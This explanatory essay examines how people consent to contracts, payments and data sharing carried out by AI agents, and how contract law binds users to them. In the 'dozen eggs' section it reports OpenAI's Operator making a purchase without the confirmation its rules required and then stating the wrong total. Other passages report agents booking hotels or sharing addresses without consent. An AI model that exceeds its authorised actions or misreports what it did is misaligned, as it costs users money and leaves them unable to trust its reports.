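# Consent to agreements made by software agents, and the limits of human review of each transaction

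## How software agents make agreements and when people are asked

A software agent is a program that takes actions for a person or a firm. Many are simple, like a script that reorders stock when a warehouse runs low. US law has long covered such programs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, applies to programs that act "without review or action by an individual", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains. An AI agent is a software agent whose actions an AI model chooses. Given a goal in ordinary language, it works out the steps without a fixed script, opens websites, fills in forms and, if it has the means, pays. Its user is the person it acts for and whom its actions may bind.

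An agent-mediated agreement is one in which a software agent makes or accepts an offer for at least one side. The term covers contracts, payments and permissions to use data. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority described a possible shift from using tools to delegating outcomes to agents that watch prices and contract terms over time and then act. In March 2026 it found early shopping agents that could search, compare and start simple actions "with user confirmation". Asking the user to confirm before an important action is the usual safeguard.

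### Banner, dialog and prompt

People see requests for consent in three forms. A consent banner is a notice on a website or in an app that asks permission to store or use data, such as the familiar cookie banner. The site's owner writes it and often benefits when people agree. A permission dialog is a system message that asks whether a program may use a resource, such as a phone's location, a folder of files or an email account. The answer usually stands until the user changes it. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement for its personal agent, Meta says that users choose whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve one action just before the agent carries it out, such as a purchase from a particular shop for a specific sum.

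Using an agent changes which consent requests the user sees, and when. The user still sees the permission dialog, but often during set-up, perhaps months before the task it governs. The confirmation prompt appears on the user's phone in the middle of a task, wherever they are. The user may never see the consent banner, because it appears in the agent's browser, which for the leading products runs in the provider's cloud. Unless the user is watching, the agent handles the banner alone.

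### One internet contract, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Find me a home internet contract for under $50 a month and sign me up." Companies already advertise something close to this. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, says that its personal agents, called dots, can catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. Suppose the agent then chooses a contract that costs $45 a month for the first year and $61 after that, and renews for another twelve months unless the customer cancels in time.

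The first agreements come before any provider has made an offer. The agent visits comparison sites and providers' pages, many of which show a cookie banner. It can accept, refuse or carry on without answering, and on some sites carrying on counts as accepting. Meta's page announcing Muse has a notice of this sort at its foot, under which "clicking or navigating the site" counts as agreement to the collection of information through cookies, so an agent would count as agreeing if it scrolled through the page. The agent could pass each banner to the user, or the user could state a preference once for the agent to apply everywhere.

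The agent may next have to open an account and accept the provider's terms to get a firm quote or place an order. The law firm Cripps, in *Artificial acceptance* (2026), distinguishes click-wrap terms, which a customer accepts by ticking a box or pressing a button, from browse-wrap terms, which a customer accepts by continuing to use the site. Cripps writes that the AI has to accept such terms in most tasks of this kind, and may do so without asking the user. A confirmation prompt could pause the agent at this point and show the user the terms or a summary.

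The agent then shares personal details. Providers need the address to check whether their lines reach the home, so while the agent is still comparing offers, it may give the address to firms the user will never sign with. Payment details are shared later and are better protected. With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service for its agents, a substitute number replaces the real card number, but the agent automatically sends the merchant the delivery address and contact information, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. The user could decide in advance, through a permission dialog, which details the agent may share and with what kind of firm. The user could also be prompted again for each recipient.

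The user has the most at stake in the contract itself, but the instruction is vague about it. The offer is under the limit at $45 a month but over it at $53, its average over two years. "Under $50 a month" doesn't specify which figure the user meant, and it doesn't cover renewal, notice periods or the fee for leaving early. Someone could ask the user about these points before the agent accepts. If nobody does, the agent resolves the ambiguity itself, and the contract may still bind the user.

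The user is most likely to hear from the agent at the last step, payment. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the Wallet's prompt shows the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card. For the internet contract, it would show a provider's name, a product name and $45. The rise to $61 and the renewal clause would appear only if the item description included them. OpenAI also cautions that approving a payment does not necessarily mean an order has gone through, so even careful users may be unsure which agreement their approval has completed.

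### Watching, away, or facing another agent

How much a user can catch depends on whether they are watching the agent work. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, tried a version of the internet task in early 2025 with Operator, an agent that OpenAI was then offering as a preview. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol* (2025) reproduces his column. Fowler was paying $68 a month and asked Operator to look for a cheaper plan in his account. It reported one at $13. In its browser window, he saw that the page showed minus $13, a discount from his current price. When he asked for the full cost, Operator gave the right total and also found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. The plan would then have cost $3 more than the one he had. Fowler caught the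 error because he was watching, found $13 implausible and asked a follow-up question. A prompt showing only the agent's first summary would have repeated the error.

Newer agents are mostly built to work while the user is away. Meta says Muse continues longer tasks after the user closes the app, then sends an update or asks for permission. Dots run all the time. The user then sees what the agent or its provider chooses to send, such as a notification, a total, or a report after the fact. They can inspect the record later, but they no longer have the pages the agent read or the offers it passed over in front of them when they decide.

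In a third setting, the provider also uses an agent. The user's agent asks for a lower price, the provider's sales agent offers six months at a discount in return for a longer term, and the two agree. Meta already advertises that Muse can negotiate for people. The Future of Privacy Forum describes direct dealings between the two sides' agents as "edging closer to reality", and reads the US model law as allowing two such systems to form a contract that no human has reviewed. Speed matters most in this setting. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four UK regulators, warns in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes its actions hard to follow. A prompt at the end can show the user the final terms, but it is a poor guide to what their agent conceded to reach them.

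A single task can move between these settings within minutes. A user starts by watching, gets bored and leaves the room.

### What consumer agents stop to confirm in late 2026

Muse appeared in the United States on 8 September 2026 and had over 10 million users by November. OpenAI introduced dots later in September, at first for its more expensive plans, and on 2 December extended them worldwide to subscribers on the $20-a-month plan. With permission, a dot can use stored passwords to sign in to the user's website accounts, and it can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which only US subscribers can use for now. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that the user confirms every payment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for each purchase, such as a fingerprint or face scan.

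Users can write custom rules for everything else a dot does. These rules sort actions into those the dot may perform on its own, those that need approval and those it may never perform, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). When a dot looks for useful things to do unprompted, it works through read-only connections and so cannot send messages. OpenAI has since tuned dots to be "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes the company, but they still check before important actions.

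Meta's agent Muse proposes an action, and a separate agent called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions sensitive enough for a check. Lower-risk actions that the user has already authorised go ahead, and users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. The payments company Stripe says that Muse users approve the total for a purchase in the chat. If a shop doesn't take Stripe's Link wallet directly, Link then issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Two rival agents, Grok Bot and Instinct, also use Link.

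Shops have started to set their own conditions for agents. Amazon has blocked Muse, while Walmart announced on 21 October that each agent would get a separate profile in the customer's account. Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reports that the customer approves every purchase by default but can instead let the agent spend up to a limit, for which Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200.

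So agents commonly stop to ask the user at payment, which is the last of the five steps in the internet example. Meta's named examples include neither cookie choices nor account terms, and Muse's purchase prompt focuses on the total. A user who wanted to see a renewal clause before the agent accepted it would have to ask in advance.

Stopping for the user's approval at payment is useful because agents still choose badly. Visa tested a range of models on shopping tasks and found that they failed to recommend a suitable product in 42% of runs, according to KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). In more than half of those failures, they recommended an unsuitable product. A user who reads the prompt can catch the wrong item. The burden on users is also light so far, because agents account for 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, according to a Bain & Company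 estimate in Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

A prompt doesn't protect anyone if the agent fails to show it. Fowler found this out in the same week as his internet experiment, through a purchase that the AI Incident Database dates to 7 February 2025. He gave Operator his address and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. The search required his logins for grocery delivery services, which he supplied without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

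Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator then switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip, a priority fee, and delivery, service and bag charges, for a total of $31.43. It reported the purchase in its own window afterwards but gave the wrong total, $19.68.

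OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including purchases. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". "Occasionally" suggests that his was not the only case, though the column gives no rate. This was one purchase by an early product, and the designs of late 2026 solve part of the problem, because an agent that cannot get a working card number until the user approves the amount cannot skip confirmation in the same way. Saved cards are harder to guard against. The login Fowler gave Operator for searching also let it spend, and agents that sign in to people's shopping accounts can still find cards stored there. Similar complaints continue, and KPBS mentions users whose agents booked a hotel, or sent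 a home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, without their consent.

Better engineering can make sure that a prompt appears, but a person can tap it without meaningfully consenting. A fingerprint on a $45 payment proves that the user was there and approved $45. Meaningful consent also requires that the user was informed, was free to refuse, meant to agree to this particular thing, and can withdraw. It is unclear whether asking the user secures such consent or mostly produces a record that the user was asked.

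The other question is whether people can review agreements as fast as agents make them. Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first, Fortune (2026) reports, and both OpenAI and Stripe plan to let users set limits within which no approval is necessary. Without such limits, an agent comparing ten providers for the internet contract might ask about every cookie banner and every disclosure of the address, then about the account, the contract and the payment. The user would have 23 requests to answer for one household bill. Meta's executives told Axios that people asked to approve every small action may start approving by reflex.

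## What makes consent meaningful

Consent changes what someone else may do. A person who walks into a stranger's dining room, for example, is trespassing unless they were invited. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power "moral magic", and Solove (2024) borrows the phrase in *Murky Consent* to explain how a click on "I agree" legitimises firms' uses of data that would otherwise be wrong or illegal.

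Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people consent to an action under a description. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for some other reason. Similarly, a user who approves "home internet, $45 a month" has hardly agreed to pay $61 a month from the second year.

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two things that hospitals both call informed consent. In autonomous authorisation, a person who substantially understands a proposal and is free from others' control intentionally permits someone else to carry it out. Institutional consent satisfies an institution's rules, for example through a signature on the right form. Either can occur without the other. A patient may sign a form without understanding it, and a sixteen-year-old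 may understand and authorise an operation that the rules let only a parent approve. Confirmation prompts, such as the fingerprint check on the $45 payment, are good at producing institutional consent.

The consent rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are meant to bring the institutional rule closer to autonomous choice. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, a firm that relies on consent must be able to show that the person consented, and any written request for consent must be in plain language and separate from other matters. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Under the same article, consent is in doubt if a firm requires it for a service that doesn't need the data.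 The regulation covers uses of personal data, not purchases in general, but its wording is close enough to the philosophers' to serve as a checklist for consent to either.

### Information and understanding

Nobody can tell a customer everything, so someone has to decide what to leave out. Eyal describes three standards that medical law has used to decide this. The oldest required doctors to disclose whatever doctors conventionally disclose. Courts later asked what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and a more demanding standard asks what the particular patient would find relevant, given their own aims. Any reasonable customer would want to know about the rise to $61. The fee for leaving early may matter only to the customer whose lease ends in eight months, and a provider can't identify that customer through a standard web page.

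People can also be told something without understanding it. Those who join clinical trials often fail to grasp that they may receive a placebo, even after a plain explanation. People often misunderstand privacy notices too. Solove describes an experiment in which Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people notices of varying simplicity. Simplifying the notices had "essentially no effect" on comprehension. False beliefs also interfere with understanding. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of people thought that having a privacy policy meant a company kept all their information confidential.

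Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of data use, argued in 2014 that better-written notices cannot solve this. A short notice omits the details that matter. A complete one, they wrote in a passage Solove quotes, "would overwhelm even savvy users because the practices themselves are volatile and indeterminate". Some of what people need to know is not yet settled when they decide. The same problem arises with an agent, which may not have chosen which firms to contact when the user instructs it.

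Some philosophers hold that a doctor need only explain a treatment clearly and fairly, and that a patient who agrees without bothering to listen has still validly consented. Eyal finds this view incomplete, because a doctor who sees that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk ought to explain it again. The owner of a consent banner cannot see when a reader has misunderstood it.

### Freedom to refuse

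Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. Few consumer agreements involve such a threat. A lack of decent alternatives is a more common worry, but it can't void consent by itself. In Eyal's counterexample, a rich patient will die without an unpleasant life-saving drug, yet can plainly still consent to taking it. One answer is to ask whether the offer itself unfairly removed options. By that test, a household can consent to a contract with the only broadband provider in its area.

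European data law is stricter. According to a GDPR recital, consent isn't free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, presumes consent is not free when a firm makes a contract depend on data the contract doesn't need. A broadband provider can require an address, but it would struggle to justify refusing service to someone who won't let it sell their browsing history.

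Manipulation is harder to spot than coercion because it leaves a person's options in place and interferes with how they choose among them. A dark pattern, a design that steers people towards a choice they would not otherwise make, manipulates whoever is viewing the page. When an agent views the page on a user's behalf, the user may choose calmly from a shortlist that someone else has already distorted. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, name advertisers, platform operators and tool providers among those who could shape an agent's behaviour through default settings or commercial incentives.

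### Specific, intended and revocable

Bioethicists usually disapprove of carte blanche consent, which lets the doctor do whatever seems best, and prefer specific consent. But Neil Manson and the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2007 that there are logical limits to how specific consent can be. Any description of an action leaves something out. Agreeing to an action under one description also doesn't mean agreeing to it under other descriptions, or to its consequences. A user who agrees to "the cheapest plan under $50" has not agreed to "a twelve-month contract that renews itself", even if both phrases describe the same plan. Consent therefore can't be completely specific, and a sensible standard is enough detail to include whatever would have changed the person's mind.

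Guidance on the GDPR calls for a separate opt-in for each purpose, which Solove thinks will overwhelm people with requests. Broader consent requires fewer requests, but it may cover disclosures people don't want. US law on video rentals once required consent each time a company disclosed what someone had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and Congress allowed one blanket consent to cover two years of viewing. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that people who agree to share everything may not be thinking of the one film they would rather keep to themselves.

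Intention is easy to overlook because a click looks deliberate. Someone who scrolls through Meta's page about Muse intends to read it, not to accept cookies, and the GDPR's requirement of a "clear affirmative action" prevents scrolling from being treated as consent. But a person can meet that requirement by pressing "accept" just to dismiss a banner, which Solove believes is what people mostly do. If an agent presses the button, the user's intention can only come from an earlier instruction.

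The power to withdraw varies with what the consent is for. Eyal notes that a patient can call off an operation after agreeing to it, but a person who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot take the signature back. Patients keep control over their bodies, while a buyer needs to be able to rely on the sale. Revocable consent to an agent's dealings can therefore mean that the user can stop the agent from doing more and learns beforehand which steps are final, but not that every purchase is reversible. Disclosure of data is often final in practice, because withdrawing consent under the GDPR doesn't make earlier uses unlawful and can't undo what a firm has already read.

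### The dispute over privacy consent

Solove set out the modern case against privacy consent in 2013. People don't read privacy policies, don't understand them if they do, usually lack the background to judge the risks, and make skewed decisions even when they have that background. Yet Solove did not want to abolish consent, because the government would then have to decide which data people may share, even for people who would happily trade their location for a discount. Solove used the term "consent dilemma" for the problem that neither relying on consent nor abolishing it works.

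*Murky Consent*, a later paper by Solove, proposes that the law stop treating consent as either present or absent. It should instead recognise a middle category that gives firms only a weak and restricted licence, along with duties towards the people whose data they use. Solove also argues that consent that looks better can be worse, because an express opt-in gives a firm more confidence in its right to the data even though the person who clicked may understand no more than before. As further evidence, Solove reports still being unable to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell after more than 25 years of studying privacy.

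In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), Richards and Hartzog think digital consent is most valid when requests are infrequent, when people can vividly imagine the possible harm, and when they have reason to take each choice seriously. These conditions are more useful for designing an agent than a general verdict on consent, because requests within the same task meet them to different degrees. A cookie banner meets none of them. The permission dialog that lets an agent read a mailbox appears rarely, but the harm is hard to picture during setup. The contract meets the conditions best, provided that the prompt mentions the renewal. The demand for specific consent conflicts with the first condition, because each extra question makes requests more frequent.

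Other scholars want to keep the stricter ideal and enforce it. Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (2026), argue that consent should change legal relationships only when the person actually understood and meant it. They would require whoever designs the consent request to produce reliable evidence of that understanding. Theirs is a minority position. Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning the notice-and-consent model "in droves". Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 270 computer-science papers on privacy law and found a strong case against relying on individuals to manage their own privacy. Yet US law has come to rely more on consent over the same decades in which doubts about it grew, according to Levinson and Pozen (2026) in *Disconsents*.

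### Clicking without reading

Patients often tell a doctor to do what seems best, and clients sign what their lawyer puts in front of them, yet few people think such consent is void. In *Online consent*, Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023) apply this idea to websites. They draw on the right not to know, which bioethicists developed for patients who don't want a diagnosis or a list of risks. The argument is that if patients may refuse surgery, they may also refuse information, which is usually less dangerous to refuse. Reading also takes time, and one estimate from 2008 valued the working time people would lose by reading every online policy at more than $780 billion. Someone who accepts terms unread may have made a reasonable decision to stop looking, like someone who buys a book at an airport without checking the reviews.

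A strong example from the literature on consent is a Jehovah's Witness who asks his doctors to do everything possible and adds that he doesn't want to know whether this will involve blood transfusions. If the doctors give him one, they have not wronged him. It would be much harder to justify giving one to a devout patient who had no idea that a transfusion was likely, because that patient, though equally uninformed, did not choose to be.

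Chomanski and Lauwaert think that a click usually shows that choice when the policy is one link away and the visitor leaves it unopened. They add that people know roughly what they are skipping. In one survey, 89% of respondents knew that Google collects personal information about its users, though respondents were less well informed about what Google does with it. The Jehovah's Witness knew exactly which subject he was declining to hear about, whereas unread terms could contain anything. His doctors also had a duty to act in his interest, but whoever writes a cookie banner has no such duty to the visitor.

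A click made without reading is best understood as consent to the ordinary terms a visitor would expect to find on the page. It is weak consent to terms the visitor would be unsure about, and it is not consent to surprising terms unless the visitor really did decide to accept whatever the page contained. This reasoning doesn't apply when an agent dismisses a banner by itself, because a user who never saw the notice didn't choose to leave it unread.

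Frischmann and Rajtmajer's proposal conflicts with the right not to know. Chomanski and Lauwaert suggest that a firm might violate that right if it made customers answer comprehension questions before they could agree. Both sides appeal to autonomy. It seems reasonable to let people skip the questions for a $45 contract, but the case for requiring them is stronger when an agent requests full access to someone's mailbox.

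### "Handle my bills"

Suppose a user gives an agent only this instruction. The agent pays the electricity bill, moves the household to a cheaper internet provider and signs a two-year phone contract to get a discount.

The user has given real consent for the agent to deal with the bills. Breadth alone doesn't undermine that consent, because all consent is unspecific to some degree. It clearly covers paying the usual electricity bill. Consent to changing provider is weak, because some people would count that as handling a bill and others would expect to be asked first. The consent doesn't cover the phone contract, which is a new commitment.

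In medical ethics, Eyal finds it fairly easy to accept a waiver that the patient can take back, such as "decide for me unless I ask to resume control". Waivers that people cannot revoke are much harder to defend, and the right to leave a clinical trial may be impossible to waive. On this reasoning, telling an agent to "handle my bills" is more defensible if the user can see what the agent has done and stop it before the next step.

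Stopping an agent may be difficult, because one instruction can set off a long chain of smaller actions. Jenkins and colleagues report the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia for three days in March 2026. These conclusions are informed judgements and do not measure how often things go wrong, but the mechanism they describe is simple. People usually think of consent as agreement to an action that is over once somebody performs it, but an agent's plan includes retries and fallbacks. An agent asked to book a restaurant might give the user's address to one provider, fail to get a table and move on to another. The first provider still has the address, although the user might have preferred to deal only with the second. A search for an internet contract could similarly leave the address with ten providers.

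A user who wants a quote presumably accepts the obvious means of getting one, so they gave some consent to the nine disclosures that led nowhere. That consent is weak, and weaker with each firm the user could not have named. It does not cover a provider's agent passing the address to another service for its own purposes. Consent is also hard to withdraw. Jenkins and colleagues warn that if the user changes their mind halfway through, the message may not reach every agent in the chain, and one of them may continue as though it still had permission. Like Meta's executives, they doubt that asking the user about every decision would help, and they leave open where to set the threshold for asking.

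### Consequences nobody could foresee

Ethicists accept that people can give informed consent to early clinical trials, even though these trials carry side effects that no one knows about. Participants agree to a risk that is partly unknown. Eyal reports that several philosophers go further and hold that consent remains valid despite poor understanding, as long as the person knows their understanding is poor.

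By that standard, a user consents to the risk after being told that an agent is experimental and may fail in strange ways. Someone who believes the agent is as predictable as a bank transfer hasn't consented to that risk, even if the failure would have surprised its makers too. The makers aren't to blame for failing to predict the harm, but they should have told users that they couldn't predict it.

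Data can also be put to uses that the original consent didn't cover. In Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), a voice actor agrees to record an audiobook, and an AI model trained on the recording later makes political endorsements in the same voice. The original consent was valid, but it covered only the audiobook. An agent's records raise the same problem. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries, whose records reveal when the home is empty. A right to withdraw consent would be most valuable when the person first learns of the new use, but it is hard, and may be impossible, to remove one person's data from a model already trained on it.

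### People who never agreed

A user who connects a mailbox to an agent also gives it the emails of everyone who has written to them. Consent covers only what is done to the person who gives it, so however well informed the user was, a friend who wrote to them about a divorce has not consented. Decisions about a joint bank account or a shared flat need the agreement of several people, and the experts in Valencia thought that agents would need ways for a group to negotiate it.

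The right not to know is weakest when ignorance may harm other people. The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon has argued that people who choose ignorance can't claim that their choice harms nobody, because they have declined to find out. Chomanski and Lauwaert reply that accepting a privacy policy seldom puts others at risk of substantial harm. That is plausible for cookies on a news site, but much less so for software that can read all of a user's correspondence and act on it. More prompts to the user would not help the people who correspond with them, because those people never see the prompts.

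## How the law binds people to agreements they did not review

Contract law requires much less than meaningful consent. A judge looks for assent, meaning outward conduct that counts as agreement whatever the person had read or understood. Under the objective theory of contract, the test is how a reasonable person on the other side would have interpreted that conduct. A tenant who signs a lease unread has agreed to it, because the landlord could see the signature but not whether the tenant had understood the terms. If private misunderstandings undid contracts, nobody could safely rely on one. The GDPR's stricter standard governs consent to the use of personal data and doesn't decide whether a contract exists.

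### Clicks, links and footers

Online, people usually show assent by clicking. US courts enforce a website's terms if the user had reasonably conspicuous notice of them and then did something that clearly showed assent, according to National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026). Neither requirement involves reading the terms. In July 2026 a California appeal court enforced a clause in the robotaxi company Cruise's terms that sends disputes to a private arbitrator. Afterwards, the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore warned organisations in *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement* that long online terms may bind them even if their representative never read them.

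Click-wrap terms are usually enforceable. Scroll-wrap terms are even stronger, because the user has to scroll through the text before accepting. Browse-wrap terms are much weaker, because a visitor may use the site without noticing them. Most websites use browse-wrap anyway, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, because companies don't want to slow their visitors down.

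Small details of layout decide cases. In 2025, a federal appeals court found that the sign-up screens of the fitness company ClassPass didn't make the legal effect of clicking clear. One screen had the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" but a button marked "Redeem now". ArentFox Schiff's *No Assent, No Agreement* (2025) describes a similar ruling about a "Pay Now" button with a link to the terms nearby. *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), from the law firm Proskauer, reports that two more appeals courts reached opposite results in 2026. One refused to enforce an arbitration clause against a consumer because the link to the terms was too inconspicuous, and the other enforced one against a customer of Rocket Mortgage. In a third case, *Hoover v Cleo AI*, a trial court found that users who had gone through a click-wrap screen had agreed to arbitration, but that a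 user of the same service who had seen only an earlier screen had not.

Karl Llewellyn, the legal scholar who led the drafting of the US Uniform Commercial Code, gave the best-known defence of enforcing unread forms. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he conceded that people who sign a standard form specifically agree only to the few terms they bargained over and to the general type of deal. They give "blanket assent" to the other clauses, as long as those are not unreasonable or indecent and don't undercut what they bargained for. In a home internet contract, blanket assent would cover a clause about returning the router, but not one that let the provider double the price at will.

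Margaret Jane Radin, in *Boilerplate* (2013), objects that nobody can agree to a clause they don't know exists. On this view, treating blanket assent as agreement weakens the idea of consent until it means little more than receiving a form. She also objects on political grounds that a legislature may give everyone the right to go to court, and firms can then take it away by printing the same clause on millions of forms. Llewellyn's exclusion of unreasonable clauses meets part of this objection, but a judge can apply it only if someone sues, and an arbitration clause may keep the dispute out of court.

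### Contracts that no human looks at

A contract can be made through a machine without human attention, but that does not make every term part of the contract. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning considered a driver at an automatic car park. He reasoned that the owner made an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the driver accepted by putting money in, as the Singapore Court of Appeal recounted in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Nobody at the car park had to know that the driver existed. Denning still refused to hold the driver to conditions mentioned on the ticket, because the ticket arrived after the contract was complete.

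Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) applies the same idea to software. In the version on the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* page, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A contract can also form between an electronic agent and a person, for example when the person does something they are free to refuse and has reason to know that it will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. The section therefore rules out the argument that a contract is invalid because nobody reviewed it, but does not affect other arguments against the contract.

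Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract doesn't fail solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable. According to the official commentary on UETA, which Proskauer quotes in an analysis of purchases by AI tools, the actions of electronic agents bind "the user of the machine", and the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine".

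That comment assumes that whoever programs the machine and whoever uses it want the same thing. Proskauer points out that a developer could build a shopping agent to favour a retail partner whose prices are worse. The purchase would then reflect both the user's request and the developer's preference, making it hard to say whose intention it expresses. Proskauer doubts that a conflict of this size would shift liability from the user to the developer, though a larger one might.

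### Whose act it was

Rules of attribution determine who is legally treated as having taken an automated action. The fullest attempt to write such a rule is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. It is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide.

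Article 5 follows the American approach, so a contract isn't invalid solely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, the system's action is attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, perhaps in the rules of an online marketplace. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. Under the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, and may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who gained from the result. This person need not have known what the system was doing at each step, and an unexpected outcome doesn't by itself break the link.

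For a shopping agent, most of these factors point to the user, who started the task and gets the goods. Control points partly to the company that runs the agent, which decides far more about its behaviour than the user does. The Model Law doesn't deal with that company's responsibility to the user. It treats the system as a tool, and a business that uses a tool in its trade ordinarily bears the risk of what the tool produces.

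Article 8 softens this, but it is optional, and UNCITRAL's guide records doubts about whether it was needed. If the party using an automated system could not reasonably have expected an action by the system, and the other party knew or should have known that the action was unexpected, the other party can't rely on it. The guide adds that Article 8 can cancel a single term and leave the rest of the contract in force.

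Two of Proskauer's hypothetical errors would probably have different outcomes under this rule. In one, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. The user would probably not be bound by the order, because no user would expect it and a pet shop should suspect a mistake when a household orders 202 boxes. In the other, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250. This user is just as surprised, but £250 is a normal price for some shoes and the shop never saw the limit. The user would probably have to pay unless another rule protected them, such as consumer law, which takes priority over the Model Law.

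### Terms that a person could have reviewed

Some countries add a condition that UETA and the Model Law lack. Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) follows the usual rule that terms bind a party using an electronic agent whether or not that party reviewed them. But when a party interacts with an electronic agent, the terms bind that party only if a person representing it could have reviewed them before the contract formed. Section 20 of South Africa's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act* (2002) contains almost the same exception. A user whose agent orders from an automated shop is both using one electronic agent and interacting with another, so the exception arguably protects them.

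This exception protects users less than it may seem to, because the statutes require only an opportunity to review the terms. An agent could accept the terms on a public web page in half a second and still meet the condition, since the user could have opened the page beforehand. The exception matters more when two agents bargain and settle the final wording only as they agree to it, because nobody could read that wording in advance unless the agents paused. The exception therefore gives a seller in Uganda or South Africa a reason to build in a pause, while section 14 of UETA gives a seller in Massachusetts no such reason.

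### Why software isn't a legal agent

The word "agent" suggests an easier answer in the law's long-standing rules for people who act for others. A human agent's contract binds the principal, the person the agent acts for, if the principal authorised it or led the other side to believe that the agent had authority. Otherwise, the principal can adopt the deal afterwards or reject it. If the principal rejects it, the other side can pursue the agent.

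Software can't be an agent in the legal sense. It isn't a legal person, so it can't be sued, and it can't agree to act for someone or owe them loyalty, as agency requires. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of US agency law, therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

As a result, users may be worse off buying through a software tool than through a human assistant. If a human assistant bought the £250 shoes, a court would ask what the customer had authorised and what the customer had led the shop to believe. If a tool bought them, the court would start by treating the customer as the buyer. Courts could apply the idea of authority without treating the software as a person. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* offers a useful way to do this by separating the authority to browse, compare,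 negotiate, spend, accept terms and renew, any of which a user might grant without the others. "Sign me up" plainly authorises one contract, but it is less clear whether it also authorises a renewal a year later. A shop that sees only a correct login and a working card cannot tell which kinds of authority the user gave.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with software that needed almost no human attention. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when the exchange had too few orders to work out a normal price. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders, so the supply of orders dwindled. The exchange's system then calculated that two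 customers who had traded with borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. On 19 April it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Over thirteen trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, but one side's mistake undoes a contract only if the other side knew of it or, in some cases, should have known. Nobody at B2C2 had known the trades were happening, so the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade.

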